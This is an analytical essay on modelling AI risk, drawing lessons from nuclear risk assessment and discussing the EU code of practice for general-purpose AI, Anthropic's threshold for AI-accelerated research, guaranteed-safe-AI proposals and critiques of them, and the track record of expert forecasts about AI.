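AI analysts have little data on harm that AI has caused and no settled list of the ways it could cause harm. In 1953, General Electric's statisticians gave up estimating the risks of Hanford's reactors for much the same reasons. None of them knew both reactors and statistics. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop that year described a similar shortage of people who understand both AI and the areas it could affect.

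The reactor engineers could borrow failure rates for pumps and valves from other industries, and a plant stayed much the same for decades. AI companies, by contrast, replace their models every few months, and criminals change their methods when defences improve. Murray and colleagues warn that cyberattack data more than a year old may be out of date. Failed attacks often go unreported, so even an attack's chance of success is hard to estimate.

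Experience also provides little evidence about how likely very rare events are. No attacker has yet caused an epidemic deliberately, but by the 3/n rule, 50 years without one would be consistent with an annual chance of up to 6%. Such a record cannot show whether Righetti's 0.15% or 1.05% is closer to the truth.

These objections are a good reason to distrust the totals, but a weaker reason to prefer capability limits. A company that sets a limit has also judged that models below it are safe enough, without specifying the attackers, the defences or the expected harm. Kaplan and Garrick gave a similar reply to critics of the Reactor Safety Study, and it is just as strong here.

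By 1978 the Reactor Safety Study's ranking of accidents had helped plants correct a faulty valve arrangement, even though nobody trusted its estimate of total risk. AI analysts still lack such a ranking. In the cyberattack models, the most important factor changed from one scenario to the next, and some of the apparent effects came from the way the AI estimator handled uncertainty. Practitioners will have little reason to use a risk model until it leads someone to a weakness they can check and fix.

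### What the EU and the companies require

The European Union comes closest to requiring risk estimates. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. It covers four main risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
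- cyberattacks
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to model how each harm could happen and to estimate its probability and severity. They may give the estimate as a number, a range or a word such as "moderate". They also have to explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation, which is close to a safety case. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused.

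A company can therefore comply without calculating a probability. Nuclear plant owners had a similar choice when they examined their plants for weaknesses, and nearly all chose probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). But they had a method that had already worked on similar plants, which AI companies lack.

The companies' own policies rely mainly on capabilities. One recent exception is Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold applies when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. The threshold sets a limit on a measured quantity, like the NRC's limit on core damage frequency, but it does not estimate harm.

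The measurement is also uncertain. According to Brinsa, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at just below two in the private version of its August report, and thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR later estimated it at about two, with a wide margin of error. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to avoid estimates and prove that an AI system is safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, who include the well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describe an approach with three parts:

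- a **world model**, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a **safety specification**, which states what must not happen
- a **verifier**, which checks that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates a limit on the chance that it does not.

Suppose a warehouse robot must never be moving when it touches a person. It travels at one metre a second and needs one second to stop. In the world model, nobody moves faster than three metres a second. While the robot brakes, it can travel at most one metre and a person at most three, so it is safe if it starts braking whenever anyone is within four metres. Nobody has to predict where people will go, because the world model allows for every direction. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of caution where it is feasible. But the guarantee fails if somebody runs at five metres a second.

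Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic but was speaking personally, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that supporters of formal verification promise too much. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that about a million programmers use.

One objection is that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved some properties of neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, but each network had only 300 neurons. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a proof would be irrelevant if it treated a computer's rounded numbers as exact, because rounding causes real faults.

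Another objection is that somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed that machines that make DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replies that biologists do not know what all of human DNA does, that the proof would need perhaps a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that the time would be better spent working out directly what could go wrong.

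That reply is strong for systems that act in the whole world, such as an AI model that gives millions of people advice, because nobody can write the equivalent of "no one moves faster than three metres a second" for everything a reader might do with an answer. It is much weaker for the warehouse robot, because engineers can measure how fast people run. James Fetzer made the same point about ordinary programs in 1988.

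Some supporters propose a more modest plan to use AI to write verified tools and rely on those instead of general AI systems. Hatfield-Dodds likes verified tools but doubts that they would replace general systems, which do many things better. A tool can also easily become an agent, because a user can repeatedly ask it what to do next and have a short program carry out the answer.

Events since 2024 fit this view. The large advances have been in proofs about ordinary software, such as Anthropic's proofs that code libraries will not crash. Such proofs can make AI safer indirectly, since a company could prove that the software confining a model has no flaw of a particular kind. That goal is short enough to write down and does not require describing the model's behaviour. No developer appears to have published the kind of guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues describe for a large language model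 acting in the real world.

### Forecasts in safety decisions

AI companies rely on forecasts in their safety decisions, but none of the leading ones appears to publish scores showing how accurate those forecasts were. Anthropic's research threshold can take effect if the company merely expects progress to double. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Outsiders cannot tell how accurate its earlier expectations were.

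Independent groups have collected forecasts about AI risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists and 22 skilled forecasters about accidental or deliberate human-caused epidemics. The median specialist put the chance of one that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI models could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems.

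Nobody can check those figures against outcomes, since even a 1.5% annual risk would usually mean decades without an event. But most of the specialists had also predicted that models would not get that good until after 2030, and tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 had done so in 2025. This does not show that 1.5% is wrong, but it means that an estimate the specialists thought was about the distant future applied to the present.

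The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran that study, had asked similar questions in a 2022 tournament. Skilled forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Models reached that standard in July 2025. The groups' Brier scores, where lower is better, were about 0.95 and 0.84, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. One question is weak evidence, but both groups also underestimated progress on several other tests.

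Forecasters with good records on world politics may therefore have no advantage on AI, and may even be too cautious, because they start from how slowly things have usually changed. Companies should not simply hire them and trust their forecasts. They could score their own staff on questions that can be settled within a year, such as when the next model will pass a given test or how many serious misuse cases the company will find.

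Risk models can also produce forecasts of this kind. Murray, Barrett and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage from cyberattacks and reported losses hardly change, the model needs revising. An "expectation" like Anthropic's can also be scored if the company gives a number and a date.
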